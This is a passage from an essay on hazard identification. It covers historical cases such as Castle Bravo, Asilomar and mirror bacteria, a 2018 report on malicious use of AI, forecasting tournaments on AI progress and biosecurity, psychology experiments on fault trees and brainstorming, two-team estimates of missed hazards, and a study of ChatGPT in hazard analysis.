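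"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" still called for further work, because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. By the time it was written, the United States had exploded several atomic bombs. Someone had noticed the hazard early and the analysis was sound, but a small group had decided in secret that the remaining doubt was acceptable.

On 1 March 1954, twelve years after Teller's question, the United States tested a new hydrogen bomb from the same laboratory in the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the prediction as 5 to 6 megatons. The fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing trawler.

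The fuel contained two isotopes of lithium. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the designers assumed that only lithium-6, which made up 40 per cent of the lithium, would react. The rest was lithium-7, which turned out to break apart when fast neutrons hit it and produce more fuel for the explosion.

Fallout was a familiar hazard by 1954. LA-602 had already warned that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere worldwide. The planners at Bikini had drawn a danger zone, but the trawler was outside it. The precautions failed because they depended on a faulty analysis.

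When they lacked data, the scientists who did the atmospheric calculation assumed that nitrogen would react as readily as possible, while the bomb's designers assumed that most of the lithium would not react at all. The bomb's yield was about two and a half times the prediction, and an error that large in the wrong direction would have exceeded a safety factor of 1.6. As at Buncefield, even a brief entry in a hazard list, "yield much higher than predicted", would have given someone a reason to ask how far the fallout could spread.

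### Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. Robert Pollack, who worked on tumour viruses, heard about the plan and telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might escape and spread. Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms), such as giving bacteria new toxin genes. Most scientists seem to have complied.

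About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume. They sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each group to a level of containment. The controls included physical ones, such as laboratories that keep air from flowing out, and biological ones, such as using bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. The participants wanted to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American medical research, turned these ideas into rules in 1976.

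The result resembled a preliminary hazard analysis, and the participants knew that its ratings were guesses. Researchers then tested some of those guesses. In one series of experiments, they put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which almost never became infected. The National Institutes of Health began to relax the rules in the late 1970s.

Scientists noticed a possible hazard before any accident and acted quickly, but they probably overestimated the danger. The later safety record is weaker evidence of this than the mouse experiments, because the precautions may have contributed to that record. Overestimating the danger was the less harmful mistake, since it delayed some laboratories by a few years and the rules could be changed.

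The organisers had limited the meeting to accidents, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. At the time, the Soviet Union was building a secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. The participants could not have stopped that programme, but anyone who treated their list as complete would have missed a severe danger of recombinant DNA.

### Mirror bacteria

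Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known life uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium could be extremely dangerous, and published a supporting technical report of about 300 pages.

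Immune systems recognise and destroy bacteria partly with molecules that fit them, and many of those molecules would not fit a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it either. A mirror bacterium might therefore spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists thought it would be at least a decade before anyone could build one.

*Wired* magazine had discussed the danger of mirror cells in 2010, when a few biologists were already interested in them. For the next fourteen years the danger was on record but overlooked, an "unknown known" in Paltrinieri and colleagues' terms. Kate Adamala, one of the scientists behind the 2024 warning, had worked towards a mirror cell but stopped after considering the risks.

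The analysis remains uncertain because testing it directly would mean creating the mirror bacterium that people fear. The bacterium might struggle to find food because it could not use many ordinary nutrients, though it could live on some simple ones that have no left or right form. Researchers can safely test parts of the argument, such as by measuring how immune cells respond to mirror molecules.

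The 38 scientists asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to support such work, unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. The Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester hosted conferences on the subject in 2025. Few scientists defended building a mirror bacterium, but there was disagreement about how early to stop. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, could help produce long-lasting medicines but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. The restraint has been mostly voluntary so far. If it lasts, no accident will prove the warning right, and sceptics will be able to say there was never a danger.

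### The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence

The case closest to a HAZID is a workshop held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017, which Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) wrote up in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The 36 listed participants included specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. On the first morning, experts gave talks on neglected risks. In the afternoon, small groups discussed scenarios and then defences. The next day, a smaller group voted on which measures seemed useful and practicable. Brundage, Avin and colleagues later did further research and sent a draft to the participants and other specialists. The workshop itself spent less than one afternoon on finding hazards, whereas a typical offshore HAZID in 1992 took at least six days.

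Brundage and colleagues listed 19 kinds of attack and illustrated some of them with short stories. They covered only technologies that existed at least as research demonstrations or seemed plausible within five years (by early 2023).

| Scenario from 2018 | By February 2023 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers imitate someone the victim knows | In 2019, fraudsters apparently used a synthetic voice to obtain €220,000 from a British energy company | In 2024, the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after a fake video conference |
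| A fake video shows a national leader saying something inflammatory | In 2022, a crude fake showed Ukraine's president telling soldiers to surrender | Better fakes have become cheap and common |
| AI does much of the work of hacking | Mostly research demonstrations | In 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that state-backed hackers had used its model this way against about 30 organisations |
| Malware uses flaws found with AI to infect hundreds of millions of devices | No known case | No known case on that scale |
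| A cleaning robot recognises a minister and explodes | No known case | No known case |

The scenarios about deception have proved the most accurate. Brundage and colleagues suggested that a chatbot might eventually pose as another person in a video chat. The robot assassin scenario has been the least accurate so far, perhaps because commercial robots improved more slowly than software that produces text, sound and pictures.

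The scenarios cannot be scored precisely, because they have no probabilities attached and were not intended as definitive forecasts. Without a date or likelihood, "malware infects hundreds of millions of devices" could hardly be proved false, although it could come true. This is acceptable in a hazard list, which is meant to make somebody check, but it gives a company little help in deciding what to check first.

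The list also had gaps. The authors deliberately left out unintended harm, mass unemployment and a race between developers to cut corners on safety. But none of the 19 entries mentions fake sexual images of real people, which had begun to circulate online a few months before publication. Five years later, Koessler and Schuett included such images among the harms that AI could already cause. The security specialists at the workshop may have been thinking mostly of states, criminals and terrorists, and less of teenagers making such images of their classmates.

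Some developers did act on warnings about misuse. Brundage and colleagues had proposed that researchers assess the risks of their work before publishing it. In February 2019 OpenAI, where several of them worked, withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because of possible misuse. It released the full version nine months later, after finding no strong evidence that people had misused the smaller versions.

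### Remembered warnings are a biased sample

These four cases probably make expert foresight look better than it is. People remember a warning if the disaster happened or if the idea was frightening enough to make a good story. They forget most warnings about hazards that turned out to be trivial. And when an accident comes from a hazard nobody noticed, there is no warning to remember.

Experts missed the hazard that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) posed to the ozone layer. In 1930 the chemist Thomas Midgley inhaled a CFC refrigerant and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. Refrigerators at the time used gases that could kill a family, so these were the right hazards to check for use in a kitchen. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not publish their finding that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer until 1974. A HAZID in 1930 with guidewords for fire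 and toxicity would have approved the gas. A guideword such as "where does it end up?" might have led someone to consider the upper atmosphere, but scientists were only beginning to understand the chemistry of ozone.

A handful of famous stories isn't enough to calculate how often experts foresee hazards correctly. A fair test would choose the technologies in advance, record every hazard that experts named, and later count how many real hazards were on the list and how many listed hazards turned out not to be real. Forecasting tournaments do part of this, because their organisers fix the questions beforehand and score the answers regardless of how memorable they are.

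### The Delphi technique

Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend that AI companies collect forecasts with the Delphi technique, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed in the 1950s. It usually works as follows:

1. A facilitator writes the questions and chooses experts with different backgrounds.
2. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons. The others do not learn who gave which answer.
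3. The facilitator sends everyone a summary, usually the median answer, the spread and the main reasons.
4. The experts answer again. Those who remain far from the median explain why.
5. The facilitator repeats this until the answers stop changing much, often after two or three rounds, and reports the remaining disagreement along with the median.

Suppose five experts estimate how many years it will be until an AI agent can run a regional power grid without a human dispatcher. They answer 3, 5, 8, 10 and 25. The expert who said 3 knows of a successful trial, and the one who said 25 expects regulators to refuse permission. After reading each other's reasons, they answer 4, 6, 8, 10 and 14. The median is still 8, but the range has shrunk from 22 years to 10.

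The panel now agrees more, but may be no more accurate. If the trial was a fluke, the experts who gave it weight have moved their estimates in the wrong direction. The reasons may be more useful than the numbers, because they show that one expert was considering what the agent could do and another what the law would allow. A careful facilitator would split the question in two before the next round.

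Anonymity lets people change their minds without embarrassment and makes it harder for a senior person to dominate, which NOPSEMA considers a danger in workshops. But the experts lose the quick exchange in which one person's remark about a crane leads another to think of the gas pipe below it.

Some Delphi facilitators begin with an open round in which experts name the risks themselves, so the process can add entries to a hazard list. If the facilitator starts with prepared questions, the experts can only assign numbers to hazards already listed.

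### Forecasts with scores

The Forecasting Research Institute runs large panels that differ from a classic Delphi but also combine many individual judgements. In 2022 it brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores them on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers had become known.

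On AI, both groups expected slower progress. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what then happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
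| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters were too optimistic about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not generally pessimistic about technology. The median forecast for annual capture by 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. A hazard team that moved all expert dates earlier to correct for pessimism would therefore have made the climate forecasts worse.

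Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individuals in the two groups failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still did not clearly beat the program. This supports extending the trend first, then asking many people instead of the most eminent one.

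In 2022 the median AI expert gave about a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 0.4 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about any of the long-term risks. Good forecasters disagreed about extinction as much as bad ones did, so a company can't find out whose estimates to believe by inviting only people with high accuracy scores.

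The institute now also surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In late 2025 it asked the panel about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on a problem set from the third quarter of 2025.

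A reader pointed out that this apparently large gap is based on only 15 problems. Fourteen per cent of 15 is about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14 per cent would solve five or more about one time in 20, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. The reader also noted that earlier models had together solved three of the problems, though each solved only one. The forecast was too low either way, because the institute will count the best score, which is already at least 33 per cent.

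Something similar happened with a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. About 84 per cent of the rise that the median expert expected over more than eight months had appeared within three weeks of the survey opening.

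The same panel predicted that artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, while superforecasters predicted 2047. It is too early to check either date. Their definition is demanding because it requires the system to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The recent record gives some reason to expect it sooner, but good results on coding and mathematics tests do not show how quickly AI will master every other job.

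Panel results also need careful reading. The institute once reported that experts gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23 per cent chance. It had asked them what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23 per cent if they expected that share of the panel to judge it rapid. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

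### From a test score to a hazard

Biology provides the best evidence on whether experts who underestimate AI progress also underestimate the danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent for 2028, or 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

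Taken literally, the experts' estimates implied that the risk was already five times as high as they had thought. But the test consisted of questions, and making a virus also requires handling cells and equipment.

The non-profit Active Site tested that part directly. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with AI models as well, and gave them eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks related to rebuilding a virus. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results.

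| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Novices who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the forecasters had expected too much of AI, and the virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result. They may have forgotten how hard their everyday skills are to learn. The percentages correspond to about five successful novices without AI and four with it, so the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. It also used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best.

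Experts can underestimate how capable AI will be while overestimating how much harm it will make possible, or the reverse. A hazard analyst needs both estimates, and should not treat an AI's high score on a virology test as equivalent to a novice making a virus with its help.

### What a forecast adds to a hazard list

Even an inaccurate forecast can improve a hazard list by adding dates. Without a date, a company can't tell from an entry such as "model helps a novice make a pathogen" whether it needs the control this year or in ten years. But forecast dates for AI have often been wrong by years, so it seems safer to tie a control to a result than to a date. The company could decide in advance to restrict access once a model passes the virology test, or once novices in a trial do clearly better with AI, and use the forecast only to judge how soon it must have the restriction ready.

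Forecasts can also help set priorities, especially when the question includes a control. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its biosecurity experts to suppose that AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths at 1.25 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies had measures against users who try to get around a model's safeguards, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. These figures could go straight into the initial and target columns of a preliminary hazard analysis. The difference of 0.85 percentage points means at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year, but the standard military matrix could easily put both risks in the same cell and so show no benefit.

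The forecasts are less precise than they appear. When Parry and colleagues asked about a similar outbreak in 2028, the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold difference. The forecasters moved much closer together after hearing the results of the trial and seeing each other's forecasts, as a Delphi panel would. A company should record the original spread, because a hazard may deserve high priority if even a quarter of well-informed people put the risk at 1 per cent or more.

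A forecast covers only the hazards named in its question. The biosecurity study covered 13 AI capabilities, and its answers would be the same even if the dangerous capability was one it left out. A panel asked in 1930 how many people CFC refrigerants would poison might have been almost exactly right without ever mentioning ozone. Panels also collect written reasons, which may mention a new hazard, but this helps only if the facilitator explicitly asks for new hazards and passes them back to the people who maintain the list.

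## Experiments on brainstorming and the completeness of hazard lists

A manager who receives a hazard list has to judge how much of the danger it covers, usually without having attended the workshop. Psychologists have tested how well people make such judgements and whether group discussion is a good way to produce a list.

### The car that would not start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, removed branches from a fault tree to see whether people would notice. The full tree showed why a car might fail to start and delay a trip by at least a minute. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems".

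One group of students saw the full tree. A second group's tree lacked the starting system, ignition and mischief, and a third group's lacked the battery, fuel and other engine problems. The researchers warned everyone that the named branches probably did not cover all possibilities. Each student then divided 100 delayed trips among the branches on the page.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later account by the same three researchers, gives figures for the second group. If those students had allowed for the missing branches, they would have moved all the trips from those branches to "all other problems".

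| Branches | Full tree | Shortened tree, if students had allowed for the gaps | Shortened tree, actual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, fuel and other engine problems | 53.2 | 53.2 | About 84 |
| Starting system, ignition and mischief | 39.0 | Not shown | Not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 46.8 | About 16 |

The number of trips assigned to "all other problems" should have grown sixfold but only about doubled. The students assigned about 8 of the 39 missing trips to that category and the other 31 to the branches they could see. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. In a repeat of the experiment, professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years of experience were almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students.

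If a hazard list is missing a section, its reader may therefore think that the listed hazards make up nearly all of the danger and that the total danger is smaller than it is. A note that the list may be incomplete probably helps little, since the students had such a note in front of them. A reviewer would do better to write their own list of hazards before reading the team's.

The experiment only partly resembles a safety review. The students had to divide up 100 trips, and nobody asked them to look for missing causes. A reviewer asked to look for them might find more.

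### Why people overlook the gaps

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may find it hard to think of causes the tree does not list. They may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to and so, for example, put a faulty ignition under "other engine problems". Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, propose a simpler mechanism, in which a person first gives every listed category an equal share and then adjusts the shares too little. With seven categories, "all other problems" starts at 14 per cent, and with four it starts at 25 per cent. This difference alone would raise the category's share by three quarters, not far from the doubling among the students.

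If this is right, the number of rows on a hazard worksheet affects how people judge the risks. Suppose a worksheet for an AI system has twelve rows for kinds of cyberattack and one for accidents. A reader who starts by giving each row an equal share of the risk assigns 92 per cent of it to cyberattacks, even if there are twelve rows only because the team included two security specialists.

Fox and Clemen found a smaller bias among people who knew more about the subject. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports the same for fault trees, although its better-informed participants still did not adjust fully for the missing branches. Fox and Clemen also found the bias among leading experts in decision analysis, so skill in estimating probabilities does not eliminate it.

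A team's confidence in its hazard list doesn't establish that the list is complete either. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer. Three or four of the ranges should have contained it, but none did. All seven engineers judged the same embankment, so their misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven. Still, the engineers were estimating a measurable height with a physical theory to help them, and a HAZID team has neither advantage when it estimates how many hazards it has missed.

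### Groups against people working alone

The advertising executive Alex Osborn made brainstorming popular. His rules were to produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, build on other people's and criticise nothing. He claimed in 1957 that the average person could think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

A year later, three psychologists compared groups of four who talked together with "nominal groups", made by pooling the ideas of four people who had worked alone and counting any repeated idea once. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many ideas as the real ones. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, counted 22 such experiments. Nominal groups did better in 18, and there was no difference in the other four, which all used groups of two.

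Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments to find out why. In the first, 48 schoolboys in Tübingen, Germany, aged 15 to 17, had 15 minutes to suggest ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign "guest workers". Half worked in groups of four and half worked alone. The researchers told some boys that they would assess each person's ideas separately, and others that they would assess only the combined ideas of four people.

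| | Ideas, individual assessment | Ideas, collective assessment | Good ideas, individual assessment | Good ideas, collective assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four people talking together | 32.3 | 23.7 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Four people working alone, pooled | 84.3 | 64.7 | 13.3 | 5.7 |

Averaged over the two kinds of assessment, the boys who talked together produced 28 ideas, while the nominal groups, which pooled the ideas of boys working alone, produced 74.5. The groups that talked therefore produced over 60 per cent fewer ideas than their members could have. Average quality was about the same, but the nominal groups had more good ideas because they had more ideas. An idea counted as good if an assistant rated it highly for both originality and feasibility.

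### Waiting for a turn

Diehl and Stroebe considered three causes. Group members may leave the work to others (free riding), fear what others will think (evaluation apprehension), or lose ideas because only one person can speak at a time (production blocking).

Free riding could explain only a little of the difference in output between boys who talked together and boys who worked alone. The boys produced more when they expected to be assessed individually, but this effect was far smaller than the difference between talking together and working alone.

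Fear of judgement reduced output in the second experiment, where 36 psychology students worked alone. Those who were not observed averaged about 63 ideas on life in the suburbs. Students who thought judges were listening behind a mirror averaged 31, and those who expected their classmates to see a video averaged 37. But in a third experiment with 64 students, the same threats did not reduce the gap between groups and individuals by a statistically significant amount. That experiment had only two groups in each condition, so it could easily have missed an effect.

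The fourth experiment tested production blocking directly. Sixty students suggested ways to reduce unemployment. Some sat in separate rooms with lights that showed when another member of their "group" was speaking, and they could talk only when nobody else was. Others had the same lights but could ignore them.

| Condition | Ideas from four people |
|---|---|
| Talking together in one room | 55.7 |
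| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing each other | 37.7 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, not hearing each other | 45.7 |
| Separate rooms, lights on but no need to wait | 102.7 |
| Working alone in the usual way | 106.0 |

The students in the third row could not hear the others, so nobody distracted or embarrassed them, but having to wait still cut their output by more than half. Lack of time was not the reason, because talk filled only 73 per cent of the session in the ordinary groups. Diehl and Stroebe suggested that people can keep only a few ideas in mind at once, and that holding on to one while they wait may prevent them from developing the next.

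Each condition had only three groups of four, so the exact figures are unreliable, but later research supports the general result. *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Mullen, Johnson and Salas, 1991) combined the earlier experiments statistically and found that groups generally did worse in both quantity and quality. The loss was greater in larger groups and when people spoke their ideas into a tape recorder instead of writing them down. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel, 2014) reviews three decades of research on the question.

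Stroebe and Diehl report in *Why Groups are less Effective than their Members* that even the most successful remedies for blocking only brought groups up to the level of people working alone. They attribute the continued popularity of group brainstorming partly to an "illusion of group effectivity".

### Students and safety engineers

Most of these experiments lasted minutes and used students with roughly the same knowledge, whereas a HAZID can last for weeks and brings together people with different knowledge. One of the 22 earlier experiments used two samples of people from industry. Their nominal groups also did better, so the result is not limited to students, but the participants were not looking for hazards.

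Production blocking probably does affect workshops. An engineer who thinks of a hazard while a colleague is talking has to wait, like the students in brainstorming experiments, and there is more waiting in a team of eight than in a team of four. Fear of judgement could be worse than in a laboratory, because a contractor who names an awkward hazard in front of the client has to work with that client for years, while a student who makes a foolish suggestion may never see the experimenter again.

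Other differences favour the workshop. A facilitator with guidewords can restart a stalled discussion, and the student groups had no one to do this. More importantly, the psychologists counted separate ideas, whereas a HAZID team also needs sequences of events. In the dropped-object example, three people might each know only one step between the falling container and the blocked escape route. If they worked alone, their pooled notes might include every step without showing how the steps combine to cause the accident.

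A workshop leader can get most of both benefits by separating the two jobs, as Diehl and Stroebe recommended: people develop ideas alone, then discuss and evaluate them together. For a HAZID, it could work like this:

1. The leader reads out a guideword and points to an area of the drawing.
2. Everyone writes down hazards in silence for five minutes.
3. The secretary collects the notes and displays them without names, merging only those that clearly describe the same hazard.
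4. The team asks what would happen next after each one, and looks for hazards that could combine.
5. Everyone gets another minute to write down anything the discussion has brought to mind.

With 40 guidewords, the five-minute periods would take 3 hours and 20 minutes in total. That is slightly longer than one session, and a typical study in 1992 had 12 to 40 sessions. Step 5 lets people benefit from each other's ideas without waiting. *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity* explains that psychologists have studied electronic brainstorming for the same reason, since people can read others' ideas on a screen and type their own at any time.

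Stroebe and colleagues found that people who choose among ideas prefer feasible ones to original ones. A team that shortens its list this way in step 4 would keep the familiar accidents and drop the strange ones, such as the one that happened at Buncefield. The secretary should therefore keep the original notes, including the ideas the team rejected.

### Estimating what two teams missed

None of these experiments measured completeness, because nobody knows how many ways there are to reduce unemployment. The total number of hazards of a new technology is also unknown, but if two teams study the same system separately, the overlap between their lists gives some indication of how many hazards both have missed. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish live in a lake, and software engineers have used it to estimate how many faults reviewers missed in a program.

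Suppose team A finds 40 hazards, team B finds 35, and 20 are on both lists. Team A found 20 of team B's 35, or 57 per cent. If team B's list is a fair sample of all the hazards, then team A found about 57 per cent of them all. Its 40 hazards are 57 per cent of 70, so the estimated total is 70. In general:

estimated total = (number found by A × number found by B) ÷ number found by both

If team A finds 40 hazards, team B finds 35, and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 35 ÷ 20 = 70. Together the teams found 40 + 35 − 20 = 55 different hazards, so about 15 remain unidentified. Team A's list is about 57 per cent complete, team B's is 50 per cent complete, and the combined list is about 79 per cent complete.

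The estimate is rough. A standard formula for sampling error gives a 95 per cent range of about 56 to 83 hazards in total, so the teams could have missed from 1 to 28. The estimate also depends on how a reviewer matches the entries. If team A wrote "brake failure" and team B wrote "corroded brake line", the reviewer has to decide whether these are the same hazard. If the reviewer accepts 16 matches instead of 20, the estimate rises from 70 to about 88.

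A larger problem is that the method assumes the teams search independently. Suppose there are another 30 hazards that neither team could have thought of, because all the members had the same training. The lists and the estimate of 70 would be the same, but the true total would be 100, and the teams would have missed 45 hazards instead of 15.

The estimate can also be too low without such a complete blind spot, if some hazards are harder to find than others and both teams have trouble with the same ones. Suppose there are 200 hazards, 100 obvious and 100 obscure. Each team has an 80 per cent chance of finding any obvious hazard and a 10 per cent chance of finding any obscure one.

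| | Obvious | Obscure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hazards | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Found by each team, on average | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Found by both | 64 | 1 | 65 |
| Found by at least one | 96 | 19 | 115 |

The formula gives 90 × 90 ÷ 65, or about 125. The teams would conclude that they had missed about 10 hazards, when they had missed 85. Almost all of the overlap is obvious hazards, so the estimate describes how well the teams find those. Obscure hazards may matter more for catastrophic risks.

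A company can reduce this error by making the teams as different as possible, choosing members from different professions and employers and, ideally, giving each team different guidewords. Two teams that use the same worksheet are likely to overlook whatever it leaves out, as people did with the shortened fault tree. But both teams should study the same parts of the system. If one studies only software and the other only hardware, they will share few hazards and the estimate will be far too high.

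Shared blind spots are hard to avoid with ordinary teams, so it seems sensible to treat the estimate as a warning that hazards are missing, never as proof that the list is complete. A small overlap between the teams' lists is strong evidence that much is missing, provided that the teams had the same scope and the reviewer matched the entries sensibly, but a large overlap may only mean that the teams think alike.

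### Language models as participants

A language model could act as an extra participant, or even a second team, at little cost. Diemert and Weber (2023) tried an early version of this in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, using ChatGPT, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. In their method, which they called co-hazard analysis, a human analyst asks the model questions and decides what to do with its answers.

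The system was a water heater in three versions of increasing complexity. Diemert and Weber described its parts, connections and operating conditions in short sentences and defined a dangerous event, such as water leaving the tank at more than 90 degrees Celsius. They then asked 78 questions based on STPA's guidewords, such as whether the controller could cause the event by switching the heater on too early.

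The two researchers, both experienced STPA users, judged the answers themselves. Each marked every word as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect, and then they discussed their differences.

| Version of the heater | Questions | Answers with something useful | Answers with something incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Middle | 28 | 20 | 14 |
| Most complex | 44 | 25 | 29 |
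| All | 78 | 50 (64%) | 46 (59%) |

The share of incorrect words rose from about 11 per cent for the simplest heater to about 36 per cent for the most complex, which still had far fewer parts than a real plant. One ChatGPT answer correctly ruled out overheating from opening the inflow valve too early, but it also included the claim that the inflow does not affect the temperature of the water leaving the tank, when in fact cold water flowing in cools the tank. An analyst who accepted that claim might later overlook the hazard of an inflow valve that sticks shut.

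Models have improved so much since then that these error rates are now only of historical interest. The design of the test is still instructive because it did not measure completeness. Diemert and Weber supplied the dangerous events and asked the model about their causes. They also told it that there were no other dangerous events, because earlier trials without that sentence had produced others, such as the water in the tank freezing. The leader of a HAZID would want suggestions like these.

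The study also had no human team for comparison, and the judges knew that all the answers came from ChatGPT. In a stronger test, people working alone, a conventional workshop, a current model and people assisted by that model would each list the hazards of the same system. Engineers who did not know the source of each list would judge whether each hazard was real, new and serious. The organisers would report false entries and missed hazards as well as useful entries.

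Past accidents are poor material for such a test because a model may have learned about them in training. If it lists a drifting vapour cloud among the hazards of a petrol depot, it may be drawing on the Buncefield reports. Recalling known accidents is useful in practice, since the planners at Buncefield overlooked accidents already on record, but it does not show that the model can find a hazard nobody has described. To test that, the organisers would need accidents that happened after the model's training ended, or a system they had built with hidden faults.

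The order of work also matters when a team uses a model. If the team starts from a polished list of 100 hazards that a model wrote in a minute, it may overlook gaps in the list, as the students and mechanics did with the fault tree. The team can avoid this by writing its own hazards first and then asking the model what is missing. The leader then needs to set aside time for checking, because an engineer may need an hour to rule out a false entry that the model generated in a minute.

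Using a model as team B in the two-team estimate requires particular caution because it may have learned from the same textbooks and accident reports as team A. The two lists could then overlap heavily because of their shared sources, even if both miss many hazards. Asking the same model twice is worse, because both lists come from the same training. If both human teams consult the same model before writing their lists, its suggestions will appear on both, and the estimate of missed hazards will fall even if the teams have missed just as many.

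## Trials that compare HAZID with other methods

Researchers can test whether HAZID is more superficial than other methods by having people use several methods on the same system and comparing the results, but they have seldom done so. In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues screened more than 600 papers and found only 20 worth including, with equivocal results. Their own study, at the University of Queensland, is one of the few trials that include HAZID.

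### Three mining workshops

Driverless trucks and remotely operated machines keep miners away from some dangers but create others where people and machines still interact. The study of these risks was required by a legally enforceable safety undertaking that Maules Creek Coal gave after an incident in April 2018, according to the NSW Government's *New report explores automation risk in mining*.

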